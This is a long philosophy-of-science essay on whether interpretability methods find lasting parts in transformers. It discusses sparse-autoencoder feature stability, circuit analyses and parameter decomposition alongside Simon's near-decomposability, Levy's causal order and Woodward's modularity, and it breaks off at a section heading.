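A transformer's weights stay the same from one input to the next. Its activations last for only one pass, a single run of the computation from input to output. The same is true of the proportions in which each attention head mixes information from different positions. A small example shows how much of the organisation is short-lived.

Take a head that works on vectors of two numbers. Let its query and key matrices both be the identity matrix, which leaves a vector as it is, and leave out the scaling step that real models use. The input has two tokens, (0, 1) and (1, 0). To find out how much attention the second token gives the first, multiply their vectors entry by entry and add up the results, which gives a score of 0. The second token's score with itself is 1. The head turns the scores into shares by exponentiating them and dividing by the total, so the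 first token's share is

e⁰ / (e⁰ + e¹) = 1 / 3.72 ≈ 27%

Now change the first token to (2, 0). Its score rises to 2, the second token's score with itself is still 1, and the first token's share becomes

e² / (e² + e¹) = 7.39 / 10.11 ≈ 73%

The weights are the same in both cases, but the two shares have swapped. A car's fuel line connects the rail to the pump whatever the driver does, whereas in an attention head the strength of the connection between two positions depends on what is at those positions.

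When a model writes text, it needs at least one pass for each new token or small group of tokens. The software normally stores the keys and values of earlier tokens to avoid computing them again, so these activations can outlast the pass that produced them and remain in use until the answer is finished. The model still computes new attention shares for each new token. A stored key could reasonably count as a persisting part in an explanation of a whole answer, but it would be a passing event in an explanation of a month of conversations.

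Identity matters less for weights than for valves. Ordinary use doesn't change a model's weights, and a company can run thousands of copies of the model without caring which one produces the next token. A part's place in the network, such as the third head in layer five, matters more. But suppose someone fine-tunes a model (trains it further) on careless medical advice, and a month later it gives careless legal advice. Explaining the legal advice by the fine-tuning has the same form as Klein's explanation, because the weights that the training altered are still in use a month later, and any copy of the fine-tuned model has the same alterations.

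### Transformations built during inference

In *The Transformer Paradigm*, Giunti and Garavaglia (2026) argue that this mixture of lasting and short-lived structure amounts to a new principle of inference. They distinguish static transformations, whose parameters stay fixed after training, from dynamic ones, whose parameters the model computes from the current input. A transformer uses its static transformations to construct dynamic ones, which it then applies to its token representations.

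They identify each transformation with a simple neural network of its own. Multiplying a vector by a matrix, for instance, is what a one-layer network does when the entries of the matrix are its connection weights. In a transformer, the outputs of some of these small networks become the connection weights of others, an arrangement that Giunti and Garavaglia call an "output-weight interconnection". The worked example contains one. The head's output at position *i* is a sum over positions *j*,

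output_i = Σ_j a_ij (W_V x_j)

where x_j is the vector at position *j*, W_V is the value matrix that training fixed, and a_ij is the attention share. The share multiplies an incoming signal, just as a connection weight does. For the second token, the weight on the signal from the first is 0.27 with one input and 0.73 with the other.

Giunti and Garavaglia cite hypernetworks and "fast weight" architectures as earlier examples of networks that generate weights for other networks. They claim that in a transformer such construction is part of all ordinary processing. They illustrate its effects with a Turing test in which a human judge talked to a person and to GPT-4.5 and had to tell them apart. When the model had a 187-word prompt describing a personality and a style of writing, judges took it for the human in 185 of 254 tests (73 per cent). When it had a 21-word prompt that only told it to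 convince the judge, they did so in 50 of 141 (35 per cent).

This contrast is large, but it is weak evidence for the proposed mechanism. Any network's output depends on its input, even if the network has no dynamic weights, and the test doesn't compare GPT-4.5 with such a network. The redescription is also optional. We could equally describe an attention head as a single fixed function that multiplies some activations by others, and both descriptions would predict the same numbers.

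The redescription does offer a way to apply the idea of persistence. A network that the head assembles for one input exists for as long as it is in use, so it persists in the only sense Klein requires. In this respect a transformer is a little like an organism that builds its own parts. But the assembled network may never occur again, and an explanation based on it covers only that input. To explain behaviour across many inputs, researchers have to cite the rule by which the head assembles such networks. The standard account of induction heads already describes such a rule (attend to whatever followed the last occurrence of the current token), which depends on the weights.

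### Whether different runs find the same features

Features seem to be better candidates for lasting parts than attention patterns, because the direction that defines a feature stays the same even as its activation changes from token to token. However, researchers find these directions by training a sparse autoencoder from random starting values. If a second autoencoder trained on the same model produced a different list of features, it would be hard to maintain that either list is *the* list of the model's parts. The model is the same in both runs, so the question is whether the autoencoder detects something that was already there. Craver's suggestion that scientists should be able to detect a component with independent devices applies here, although two autoencoders that differ only in their random seed are barely independent.

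Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two autoencoders on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small open language model. Each had 32,768 features and saw the same eight billion tokens in the same order, so they differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights. An algorithm then paired each feature in one autoencoder with a feature in the other to maximize their average similarity, measured as the cosine of the angle between their directions (1 if the directions coincide, 0 if they are at right angles). The algorithm did this once for encoder directions and once for decoder directions. A feature counted as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine of at least 0.7 in each case.

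The two runs shared only 42 per cent of their features. When Paulo and Belrose increased the runs to nine, about 35 per cent of the features in a typical run still appeared in no other. On the larger Llama 3 8B, two autoencoders with 131,000 features each shared just 30 per cent of them. Some of the unshared features were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while the feature paired with it in the other run responded to characters inside longer words.

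The overlap rose with longer training and fell when the autoencoders had more features. It was higher for autoencoders trained with the penalty on the sizes of the entries than for "TopK" autoencoders, which keep the *k* largest entries for each token and set the rest to zero. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a list of features is a "pragmatically useful decomposition" and not a complete inventory of what the model uses.

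Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found more encouraging results. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders, each with 16,384 features, on one layer of GPT-2. For each feature, they calculated the proportion of the other 95 runs that contained a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. The average was about 0.75. Many features appeared in nearly every run, a smaller group appeared in almost none, and few fell in between. This average is higher than Paulo and Belrose's figure, but the two studies used different models, layers and matching rules, so the difference doesn't show that autoencoders have improved.

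The features that recurred also contributed more to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions. Because unstable features are active less often, Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many of them as of the stable ones, but this still did much less damage to both. The unstable features tended to respond to superficial properties of the text. The word "substring" appeared in 39 per cent of their automatically written descriptions, compared with 11 per cent for stable features.

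They also found that unstable features, taken together, span much the same region of activation space in every run. A small example shows how this can happen even if no individual feature recurs. Compare the three axes of ordinary space, (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), with these directions:

(−1, 2, 2)/3, (2, −1, 2)/3, (2, 2, −1)/3

These three vectors also have length one and are at right angles to one another, so they can describe every point that the axes can. But the highest cosine between any of them and any axis is 2/3, just under the threshold of 0.7. A researcher who counted only matches would conclude that the two sets had nothing in common.

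Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that much of the disagreement between seeds is of this sort. If so, the region may be the real part and the individual directions arbitrary ways of dividing it, though calling the region a part wouldn't explain much because it is so large. Its effective dimension is around 60 per cent of that of the whole space, compared with about 80 per cent for the stable features. A more practical option is to keep the features that recur. When they pooled features from many runs, built new autoencoders from the most reproducible features and trained them briefly, these reconstructed activations almost as well as ordinary autoencoders did.

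The share of features that are stable can depend heavily on a setting the researcher chooses. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained three autoencoders on Pythia 70M at each of three values of one such setting, *k*. They counted a feature as stable if it had a match in both of the other runs. The share of stable features was 64 per cent at *k* = 64, 56 per cent at *k* = 128 and 3 per cent at *k* = 256. Most features at *k* = 256 were hardly ever active, but even among the active ones only about 16 per cent were stable. All the runs used the data in the same order, which probably makes features easier to match.

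Lim and colleagues also showed that researchers can often tell from a single run which features are stable. The best clue is how close a feature's direction is to those of its ten nearest neighbours, with closer features more likely to be stable. Given one stable and one unstable feature at random, this measure alone ranks the stable one higher about 82 per cent of the time, and six simple measures together do so about 87 per cent of the time. The researchers had expected isolated directions to be the ones every run would find. Matched features were active on the same tokens, with a typical correlation of 0.90, while the second-best matches showed almost no correlation. This suggests that features in crowded areas don't appear stable simply because they have more chances of a lucky match.

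### Circuits across prompts and training

Training is a harder test of persistence than a change of seed, because the network itself changes during training. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, followed the circuits for a few simple tasks through 300 billion tokens of training, in models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The components for a task appeared at similar points in training across model sizes. After that, a function could move from one attention head to another while the overall algorithm stayed the same.

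This case meets only one of Klein's two marks, because some head is always there to do the job but it isn't always the same one. A circuit diagram that names particular heads can go out of date if the developer continues training, while a description of the jobs and their order may remain accurate. Heads are still less interchangeable than cI molecules, because at any given moment a specific head does the job and removing it makes a difference.

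Changing the prompt doesn't change a model's weights, but it may change which ones contribute to the output. A circuit in GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ..." with "Mary". Some attention heads detect that one name has occurred twice, others suppress that name, and others copy the remaining one. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani et al., 2024) tested prompts on which this procedure should fail, for instance because both names occurred twice. The model used all the same components, with some extra connections feeding into them, and the circuit still worked surprisingly well. The components therefore generalized to new prompts better than the original explanation of how they work. This result covers one task in one small model, so it is weak evidence about circuits in general.

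### Looking for parts in the weights

Since the weights are what lasts, one might look for parts there and not among the activations. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, take this approach. They write all of a network's weights as one long vector θ and look for components that add up to it:

θ = P₁ + P₂ + … + P_C

The components should sum to the original weights (faithfulness), the network should need as few of them as possible for any one input (minimality), and each should involve as little machinery as possible (simplicity). Suppose a network has stored the fact that the sky is blue. The fact may be spread across many neurons in several layers, but Braun and colleagues contend that a single vector in weight space implements it. Removing that vector should change the output only when the network is using the fact.

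Faithfulness alone can't determine what the components are, as the two sets of directions above show. For each direction *v*, the matrix *vv*ᵀ keeps the part of an input that lies along *v* and discards the rest. In both sets, the three matrices add up to the identity matrix. Minimality can distinguish between the sets. If each input lies along one of the axes, the network needs only one matrix at a time from the axis set, but all three from the other. If inputs are spread evenly in every direction, the two sets are equally minimal.

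Braun and colleagues' method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, uses gradients to estimate how much each component matters for a given input. It then runs the network with only the most important components and adjusts them until the output matches the original network's. The method recovered the right components in three toy networks whose mechanisms the researchers already knew. But each component took up as much memory as the whole network, and the method worked only if researchers guessed fairly accurately how many components an input would use.

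*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) removed both obstacles. The method splits each weight matrix into "subcomponents", each of which reads from one direction and writes to another. For every input, an auxiliary network gives each subcomponent an importance *g* between 0 and 1, and the procedure multiplies the subcomponent by a random number between *g* and 1. If *g* is 0, the procedure may keep the subcomponent, remove it or shrink it by any amount, and the output is supposed to stay the same. A penalty on high values of *g* keeps the procedure from marking everything as important. The method worked on all the earlier toy networks and on two on which the attribution-based method had failed. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Smith, 2025) then used a version of it to recover the expected two-step circuit from a toy model of induction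 heads, and to find subcomponents for concepts such as "golf" and "basketball" in GPT-2 small.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) published the first decomposition of a full language model, with four layers and 67 million parameters, in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. In addition to the random removals that earlier work had relied on, they searched for the combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents whose removal would do the most harm. They found about 10,000 subcomponents in use, of which the model needed an average of 205 at each position in a text. On this picture, a model has a large permanent stock of parts and uses about 2 per cent of them at each position.

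These parts often cut across standard units such as attention heads. The model, like many language models, has a head that mostly attends to the preceding token. But Bushnaq and colleagues traced that behaviour to one subcomponent of the query weights and one of the key weights, both spread over several heads and important at nearly every position. Removing the pair's contribution destroyed attention to recent tokens in all the heads that had attended to them strongly. If this is right, the "previous token head" is not quite the part responsible for attending to the previous token.

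The decomposition is far from exact. When Bushnaq and colleagues kept only the subcomponents marked as having any importance, the model predicted text about as well as the original had after 12 per cent of its training. A brief search for harmful removals found none that did much damage, but a longer search found some that ruined the model's output.

Looking for parts in the weights did not solve the problem of seed dependence either. Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed the model with different random seeds, matched each item with the most similar one in the other run, and averaged the cosine similarities of the pairs. They did the same for transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but predict a layer's output from its input.

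| What they compared across seeds | Average cosine with best match |
|---|---|
| Transcoders trained to match each layer's output | 0.81 |
| Cross-layer transcoders trained the same way | 0.61 |
| Weight subcomponents, directions they read from | 0.52 |
| Weight subcomponents, directions they write to | 0.48 |
| Transcoders trained to match the model's final output | 0.44 |
| Cross-layer transcoders trained to match the final output | 0.35 |
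| Weight subcomponents before any training | 0.13 |

The subcomponents are much more alike than chance would make them and slightly more alike than transcoders with a comparable training objective, but far less alike than ordinary transcoders. Bushnaq and colleagues doubt that this matters much. Neural networks may learn well partly because many different settings of their weights work, and there may likewise be "an entire space" of equally good decompositions. The results could also mean that the training procedure often stops short of the best decomposition. Either way, weights can persist even if there is no single correct way to divide them into parts.

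Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, agree that the weights alone do not determine the division, and use activations to narrow it down. Their method learns features and weight components together and pairs them one to one, so that a component operates only when its feature is active. It also checks each component's contribution at the output of its matrix, whereas the earlier methods relied mainly on the model's final output. This let them decompose individual matrices in much larger models, including the eight-billion-parameter Qwen-3-8B.

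To test whether components made sense, Cao and colleagues showed a language model four pieces of text on which one component was active and a fifth on which a different component was, and asked it to find the odd one out. For a matrix in Gemma-2-2B, the model succeeded 62 per cent of the time with their components and 20 per cent, no better than guessing, with components from the method of Bushnaq and colleagues. Cao and colleagues also recovered the main steps of the circuit that completes the sentence about Mary and John, without training on any information about it. This is better evidence than agreement between two seeds, because earlier researchers had found those steps by a quite different method. However, the encoder that picks out the features is a variant of the TopK design, whose features depend heavily on the seed, and the weight components could well depend on it too.

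## Why parts that interact with few others make a system explicable

Klein's third mark of a mechanical part is causal conservativeness, meaning that the part interacts with few other components, and in few ways. This reduces the number of observations needed to learn how a system works. Suppose a system has ten components, each either on or off, and what each one does may depend on all the others. To learn how one component behaves, an experimenter would have to observe it under all 2⁹ = 512 combinations of the other nine, or 5,120 observations for the whole system. If each component depends on only two others, and the experimenter knows which two, the experimenter needs only four observations per component, or 40 in all.

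The components can be complex, as long as each one affects only part of the system. Someone can then study each component's effects separately and combine the results. A Rube Goldberg machine, for example, uses elaborate parts to do something trivial, but it is easy to follow because each part sets off only the next one.

Causal conservativeness is about how many interactions a part has. It leaves open how strong they are, and whether the parts form groups.

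### Near-decomposability

Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, observed that many complex systems consist of subsystems that have subsystems of their own, as organs consist of tissues and tissues of cells. He called such a system *nearly decomposable* if the interactions between its subsystems are weak, though not negligible, compared with those inside them. Each subsystem behaves almost independently of the others in the short run, and in the long run depends only on their aggregate behavior.

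His example is a building whose outer walls let no heat through. The walls between its rooms insulate well but not perfectly, and flimsy partitions divide each room into cubicles. At first the temperature varies from cubicle to cubicle. After several hours, the cubicles within each room have almost the same temperature, but the rooms still differ. After several days, the temperature is nearly the same throughout the building.

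A building with two rooms of two cubicles each is small enough to work out. The cubicles in the first room have temperatures a₁ and a₂, and the cubicles facing them across the wall in the second room have temperatures b₁ and b₂, respectively. The table gives the rate of heat exchange between each pair of cubicles, per hour and per degree of difference.

| | a₁ | a₂ | b₁ | b₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
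| a₁ | – | 1 | 0.01 | 0 |
| a₂ | 1 | – | 0 | 0.01 |
| b₁ | 0.01 | 0 | – | 1 |
| b₂ | 0 | 0.01 | 1 | – |

The large numbers all fall in two square blocks along the diagonal, and everything outside the blocks is small or zero. This is Simon's formal definition of a nearly decomposable matrix. The first cubicle's temperature obeys

da₁/dt = (a₂ − a₁) + 0.01(b₁ − a₁)

and the other three equations have the same form. The difference between two cubicles in a room shrinks at a rate of about 2 per hour, because one cools while the other warms, so it halves in (ln 2)/2 ≈ 0.35 hours. If A and B are the average temperatures of the two rooms, the exchanges within each room cancel out, leaving

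dA/dt = 0.01(B − A)

The difference between the rooms therefore shrinks at 0.02 per hour and takes (ln 2)/0.02 ≈ 35 hours to halve.

Suppose the cubicles start at 30 and 20 degrees in the first room and at 16 and 14 in the second. After three hours, the first room's cubicles differ by about 0.02 degrees, while the rooms are still 9.4 degrees apart. From then on, one thermometer per room is enough. If the second room had started ten degrees colder, the first would be only 0.1 degrees colder after an hour, though eventually it would be five degrees colder. It wouldn't matter which of the second room's cubicles had started colder, because the equation for A contains only the average B.

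If the wall conducted heat as well as the partitions do, the difference between the rooms would also halve in 0.35 hours. One thermometer per room would never be enough, and grouping the cubicles by room would make no more sense than grouping each with the cubicle it faces.

Near-decomposability therefore partly answers Franklin-Hall's complaint about arbitrary parts. Quarter-neurons are causally conservative, but the material on either side of a cut between them interacts as strongly as any other adjacent material nearby, and moving the cut slightly would make no difference. Povich and Craver suggest in *Mechanistic Levels, Reduction, and Emergence* that nearly decomposable mechanisms divide most naturally at the interfaces between components.

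The answer is only partial, because whether a system looks decomposable depends on the variables we use to describe it. We could describe the same building by its overall average temperature, the difference between its rooms, and the sum and the difference of the two within-room differences. These four quantities don't interact. The average stays constant and the others shrink at 0.02, 2 and 2.02 per hour. But a similar description exists even if the wall conducts as well as the partitions, so finding one doesn't show that the building has separate rooms. The choice of variables also matters for neural networks, which researchers can describe by directions in activation space instead of by neurons, because a network that looks entangled in one description may look much less so in another.

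### Why nearly decomposable systems arise

Simon acknowledged that nearly decomposable systems are a tiny share of all conceivable ones, but he thought they were common in nature. He explained this with a parable about two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, whose watches have about 1,000 parts each. Whenever the phone rings, Tempus has to put down his unfinished watch, and it falls apart. Hora builds stable units of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger unit, and joins ten of the larger units into a watch. When he is interrupted, he loses only the unit he is working on.

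Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance of an interruption each time either man adds a part. Tempus completes a watch in only 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ of his attempts, or about 44 in a million. Hora has to complete 111 units per watch, but he succeeds in 0.99¹⁰ of his attempts, or about nine in ten. Simon also estimated that an interruption costs Tempus 100 parts' worth of work and Hora five. He multiplied the three ratios to find how many times longer Tempus takes:

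(1/111) × (100/5) × (0.99¹⁰/0.99¹⁰⁰⁰) ≈ 4,000

This is about twice the correct figure, because it counts five parts for every attempt Hora makes, when most of his attempts succeed and take ten. The expected number of parts added to complete an unbroken run of *n* is (0.99⁻ⁿ − 1)/0.01. That comes to about 2.3 million for Tempus and 1,170 for all of Hora's units, a ratio of about 2,000. At one part a minute, Hora needs about 20 hours of work and Tempus more than four years.

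Hora's advantage depends heavily on how often the phone rings. If the chance of an interruption is 0.1 per cent, Tempus takes only about one and a half times as long as Hora. If the phone never rings, Tempus finishes first, because he has no units to join.

The parable supports the idea that hierarchies are common because, of all possible complex forms, they are the ones that have time to evolve. It assumes that parts come together one by one, that unfinished assemblies fall apart, and that stable intermediate forms are available. Simon admitted that these assumptions weren't very realistic and didn't take the number seriously. His premise also doesn't guarantee near-decomposability, since units that are stable on their own could still interact strongly once joined.

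Povich and Craver consider the objection that watches don't reproduce and that evolution doesn't assemble organisms piece by piece. They reply that Simon's point is more general. Nearly decomposable systems are more stable than holistic ones because one component can be damaged and repaired without upsetting the rest. We should therefore expect to find such systems wherever something survives random disturbances.

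However, a system can also be stable because it has many similar parts. In *Causal Order and Kinds of Robustness* (2017), Levy gives the example of a bridge with more beams than it needs, which can stay up when one cracks. He also cites a calculation by Howard Berg and Edward Purcell, who found that a cell with receptors on far less than 1 per cent of its surface can detect a chemical about as well as one with receptors everywhere. The cell could therefore lose many receptors without losing much sensitivity. The stability in these cases does not come from a division into weakly interacting subsystems, so stability alone is weak evidence of near-decomposability.

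Four decades after the parable, Simon published an argument that doesn't depend on assembly. *Near Decomposability and the Speed of Evolution* (2002) argues that nearly decomposable organisms gain fitness much faster than others under mutation, crossover and natural selection. This is plausible because a mutation that improves one component of such an organism is less likely to harm another.

### Whether the argument applies to trained networks

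Developers train neural networks by *gradient descent*. The procedure measures the network's error on some examples, works out for each weight whether a slight increase or decrease would reduce the error, and adjusts all the weights together. Nothing in this process resembles the ringing phone, because a half-trained network doesn't fall apart when training stops. Developers can save it and continue later.

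Another of Simon's examples is closer to how neural networks are trained. A safe has ten dials with 100 settings each, so a burglar trying combinations at random would need about fifty billion billion attempts on average. If each dial clicks when it reaches the right setting, the burglar needs only about 500. The gradient is a little like a click for every weight. But the clicks help because the right setting for one dial doesn't depend on the others, whereas the best change to one weight depends on the current values of the rest. Gradient descent recalculates the gradient after every step, so it can make progress even when a network's parts depend heavily on each other. This removes much of Simon's reason for expecting separable parts.

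His argument from natural selection is also weaker for neural networks. Mutations occur regardless of their effects, so it helps if the harmful effects stay local, while gradient descent can coordinate changes across the whole network. Still, training a network on one task can destroy what it learned from another (catastrophic interference), and making its parts more separate can reduce this loss.

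Bechtel (1997), in *Dynamics and Decomposition*, describes a system that Jacobs, Jordan and Barto built in 1991, with three small networks and a fourth that selected which of them should respond. They trained it to identify either a letter or the letter's location. It came to use one network for location and another, with an extra layer of units, for identity, although nobody had assigned these tasks. Training can therefore produce a division of labour, though here the researchers had supplied the separate networks and training only determined what each would do.

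In a transformer, a component can influence any component in a later layer through the residual stream, so the model's tasks are not separated into compartments. Simon met a similar difficulty in economics, where most prices depend mainly on a few others but consumption has strong links to almost every industry. He treated consumption separately and kept the rest of the decomposition. Researchers could treat the residual stream the same way, but they would still have to measure how much the components affect one another through it.

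### Decomposition as a fallible strategy

In *Discovering Complexity*, Bechtel and Richardson (1993) treat decomposition and localisation as heuristics that often help scientists find a mechanism but can mislead them. Decomposition means distinguishing a system's component tasks and structures, and localisation means assigning the tasks to the structures.

Scientists often start by assigning a whole activity to one component. In 1861, for instance, Paul Broca attributed articulate speech to an area in the frontal cortex. Bechtel thinks such simple proposals are useful partly because new evidence can quickly show what is wrong with them. In 1874, Carl Wernicke distinguished several language tasks and assigned them to different areas. Later researchers often find feedback between the components and end up describing what Bechtel and Richardson call an integrated system.

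How well the strategy works depends partly on how much a system's organisation matters. At one extreme, an aggregate such as a pile of sand has no organisation to discover. In other systems, the parts have different jobs but would behave in much the same way on their own. In an integrated system, the organisation helps determine what each part does. Bechtel's example in *Biological Mechanisms* is an enzyme, whose speed depends on the concentrations of the substances around it, so a biochemist who isolates it may disrupt the operation under study.

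In systems at the other extreme, organisation matters so much that assigning a separate function to each component explains very little. Scientists once gave up on finding mechanisms in such systems and settled for accurate descriptions. Bechtel and Richardson describe a newer alternative, which uses mathematical models to show how a system's behaviour arises from interactions among many simple components.

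The strategy can fail because it assumes that nature is largely decomposable and hierarchical, which is sometimes false. Its failures can also be hard to notice. Simon wondered whether we understand the world because it is hierarchical, or whether it only looks hierarchical because we fail to notice the parts that aren't. He thought that evolution made the first explanation "at least half the truth". His evolutionary arguments don't carry over well to neural networks, where researchers who look for small, separate circuits may find the behaviours that have them and overlook the rest.

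A system is easier to explain when its parts interact with few others, but a densely connected system can still have distinct working parts. Bechtel cites Felleman and Van Essen's model of the macaque visual system, which has 32 brain regions and roughly 300 connections, about a third of all possible ones. Different regions still specialise in colour, shape or movement. For decomposition, Bechtel requires only "first-order independence", which means that we can say what each component does even though others modulate it.

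### Causal order

Arnon Levy's *Machine-Likeness and Explanation by Decomposition* (2014) proposes a different condition for decomposition to succeed, which he calls causal orderliness. In his later paper, Levy defines a system as orderly, with respect to some behaviour, to the extent that:

1. different components play different roles in producing the behaviour; and
2. they play these roles because of their local relations to other components.

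A ribosome, the molecular complex that builds proteins, is highly orderly because each of its parts has to act at a particular time and place, on particular neighbours. A cloud of diffusing particles is highly disorderly, since the particles are nearly identical and it doesn't matter which of them is where. Levy treats order as a matter of degree and as relative to a behaviour, so the same ribosome is orderly in making proteins but disorderly in giving off heat.

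A system can have either order or near-decomposability without much of the other. Simon's building is nearly decomposable but not very orderly, since all the cubicles do the same thing. The macaque visual system has a clear division of labour but many connections between its regions. Order seems closer than near-decomposability to what a mechanistic explanation needs, because the explanation has to describe what different parts contribute. Weak connections mainly make those contributions easier to find.

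The two attention heads in the induction circuit are orderly in Levy's sense because they do different jobs and the later one uses the earlier one's output. If thousands of neurons each nudged the model towards the same answer, that behaviour would be disorderly, and a list of the neurons would explain little. One network could easily contain both kinds of behaviour. Levy and Bechtel (2016) add in *Towards Mechanism 2.0* that decomposition and localisation are unlikely to work on mechanisms that lack discrete parts, a stable organisation or clear boundaries.

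White (2016), in *Decomposing complexity*, argues that Bechtel and Richardson make too much of feedback. White's test for biochemical pathways is whether the causal laws that govern the parts stay the same when the parts are back in the pathway, rather than whether the pathway is nearly decomposable. If the small building's wall conducts heat as well as its partitions do, the building is no longer nearly decomposable. But someone could still test the wall and each partition separately and predict every temperature from the results, because they conduct heat in the same way wherever they are. White thinks that the laws in biochemical pathways are often highly sensitive to context, so studying their parts in isolation may often be unjustified.

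## Changing one part while the others stay the same

White asks whether a part follows the same laws inside a system as it does on its own. A related question is whether someone could change how one part behaves without changing how the others do. If this is possible for each of a system's causal relations, philosophers of causation call the system *modular*. Network scientists and psychologists use the same word for quite different things, so evidence for modularity in one sense is easily mistaken for evidence of it in another.

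### Three meanings of modularity

In network science, a network is modular if its nodes form clusters with many links inside them and few between them. A common measure gives each cluster a score and adds the scores up. The score is

L/m − (d/2m)²

where m is the number of links in the whole network, L is the number inside the cluster, and d is the total number of link-ends attached to the cluster's nodes. L/m is the share of links that fall inside the cluster, and (d/2m)² is roughly the share that would do so by chance. Two triangles joined by a single link have seven links in all. Each triangle scores 3/7 − (7/14)² ≈ 0.18, for a total of about 0.36, whereas treating the whole network as one cluster gives 0.

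In psychology, a module is a specialised mental faculty. The philosopher Jerry Fodor made this sense well known in the 1980s. He argued that faculties such as vision handle one kind of input, work quickly and automatically, and have no access to most of what a person knows. This lack of access would explain why two lines in an optical illusion still look unequal to someone who has measured them and found them equal.

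Being able to change one causal relation alone is different from both of these. If a telephone exchange joined every pair of telephones by a separate cable with its own switch, it would have no clusters, but anyone could change one connection without changing the rest. Chemical reactions, by contrast, could form two tight clusters and still all speed up when the temperature rises. If nothing but temperature could alter the reactions, nobody could alter just one. Similarly, two mental faculties could be specialised and still share so many neurons that any injury to one changed the other. Goodman-Wilson (2011), in *The Manipulated Mechanism*, therefore discusses Fodor's modules separately from the modularity that Woodward and the philosopher Daniel Hausman defend, which is about causal relations.

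### Equations that fit the same observations

The point of the causal sense is easiest to see in a small system of equations. Suppose that three quantities obey

Y = 2X + V

Z = 3Y + 4X

where V stands for everything other than X that affects Y. Call this system A. Substituting its first equation into its second gives Z = 3(2X + V) + 4X = 10X + 3V, so the same quantities also obey system B:

Y = 2X + V

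Z = 10X + 3V

The two systems fit exactly the same observations. If X and V are both 1, for example, each gives Y = 3 and Z = 13. But they represent different causal relationships. In system A, Y affects Z, whereas in system B, X and V affect Z directly and Y has no effect on it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes how the computer scientist Judea Pearl represents an intervention in such a system. He replaces the variable's equation with a fixed value and leaves all the other equations alone. Setting Y to 0 gives Z = 4X in system A but leaves Z = 10X + 3V in system B. This experiment can show which system is right, although watching the undisturbed system cannot. With X and V at 1, Z should fall to 4 if system A is right and stay at 13 if system B is.

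Pearl's procedure relies on modularity because it assumes that we can replace the equation for Y without changing the equation for Z. Suppose that system A is correct and that some change raises the effect of X on Y from 2 to 5. In system A, only the equation for Y has to change, to Y = 5X + V, but in system B the equation for Z also has to change, to Z = 19X + 3V. Woodward (2002), in *What Is a Mechanism?*, treats this kind of knock-on change as a sign that the system is divided up incorrectly.

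### Woodward's condition on mechanisms

Woodward proposes that an acceptable model of a mechanism must describe an organised set of parts, each governed by a generalisation that holds under at least some interventions. It must be possible to change each generalisation without changing the others. The model must also show how the system's output would vary with the inputs to the parts and with changes in the parts themselves. He offers these only as necessary conditions, so a model could meet them all and still be a bad one.

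His simplest example is a block sliding down a slope. Gravity pulls it down the slope and friction resists, so its acceleration is

a = g sin φ − μg cos φ

where g is the strength of gravity, φ is the angle of the slope and μ measures how rough the surfaces are. On a 30-degree slope with μ = 0.3, the block accelerates at about 2.4 metres per second squared. Greasing the slope might reduce μ to 0.1. This doesn't affect the pull of gravity, so the acceleration rises to about 4.1. Moving the original slope to the moon is a more interesting change, because it weakens both forces. The block now presses less hard on the slope, so there is less friction. But friction is still 0.3 times the force with which the block presses, and the formula correctly gives about 0.39. Modularity requires that the *rule* for friction stay the same when someone changes gravity. It doesn't require that the *amount*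 of friction stay the same.

Woodward's biological example is the bacterium *E. coli*, which makes the enzymes for digesting lactose only when lactose is available. In François Jacob and Jacques Monod's model, one gene produces a repressor, a protein that blocks the genes for the enzymes. When lactose is present, a substance formed from it disables the repressor. If the system is modular, breaking the repressor gene doesn't change how the enzyme genes work, so the model predicts that mutants with a broken repressor gene will make the enzymes all the time, and they do. If lactose instead switched on the enzyme genes directly, these mutants should still need lactose to make the enzymes.

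In another experiment, the bacteria start with broken copies of both the repressor gene and the gene for one enzyme, so they can't make the enzyme. When they receive a piece of chromosome with working copies of both genes, they make the enzyme for a while and then stop, presumably because the repressor takes time to build up. Predicting this would probably have required treating the two genes as parts that can be changed separately.

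### Modularity and the meaning of causation

Hausman and Woodward (1999), in *Independence, invariance and the causal Markov condition*, connect modularity to causation in general. In probabilistic terms, modularity says that once the direct causes of Y have particular values, setting any other variable X makes no difference to the probability of Y:

P(Y | direct causes of Y) = P(Y | direct causes of Y, X set to x)

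The causal Markov condition is a similar claim about observing X. Once we know the direct causes of Y, we learn nothing more about Y by observing X, unless X is an effect of Y. For example, if air pressure is the only direct cause of a storm, someone who knows the pressure learns nothing more about the storm from a barometer. Many methods for inferring causes from statistics rely on this condition. Hausman and Woodward argue that it is implicit in the idea that we can use causes to manipulate their effects, so giving up the condition means giving up that idea.

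Roughly, their argument is that once we hold the direct causes of X fixed, whatever still makes X vary works like a natural intervention on it. Modularity then implies that the leftover variation in X is unrelated to Y unless X causes Y. Cartwright (2006), in *From metaphysics to method*, calls the argument invalid and objects that its premise concerns one kind of test for causes, not our ability to use them. Steel (2006), in *Comment on Hausman & Woodward on the causal Markov condition*, also finds it invalid and adds that its conclusion is weaker than the Markov condition. He thinks a reformulated version of modularity would repair it but doubts that the result would be very illuminating. Hausman and Woodward had already conceded some gaps and rebuilt the argument in *Modularity and the Causal Markov Condition* (2004). The dispute matters for statistical inference and for what "cause" means,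 but it has little bearing on the sliding block or the bacterium, because Woodward's condition on models of mechanisms doesn't depend on the Markov condition.

### Few interactions and independent change

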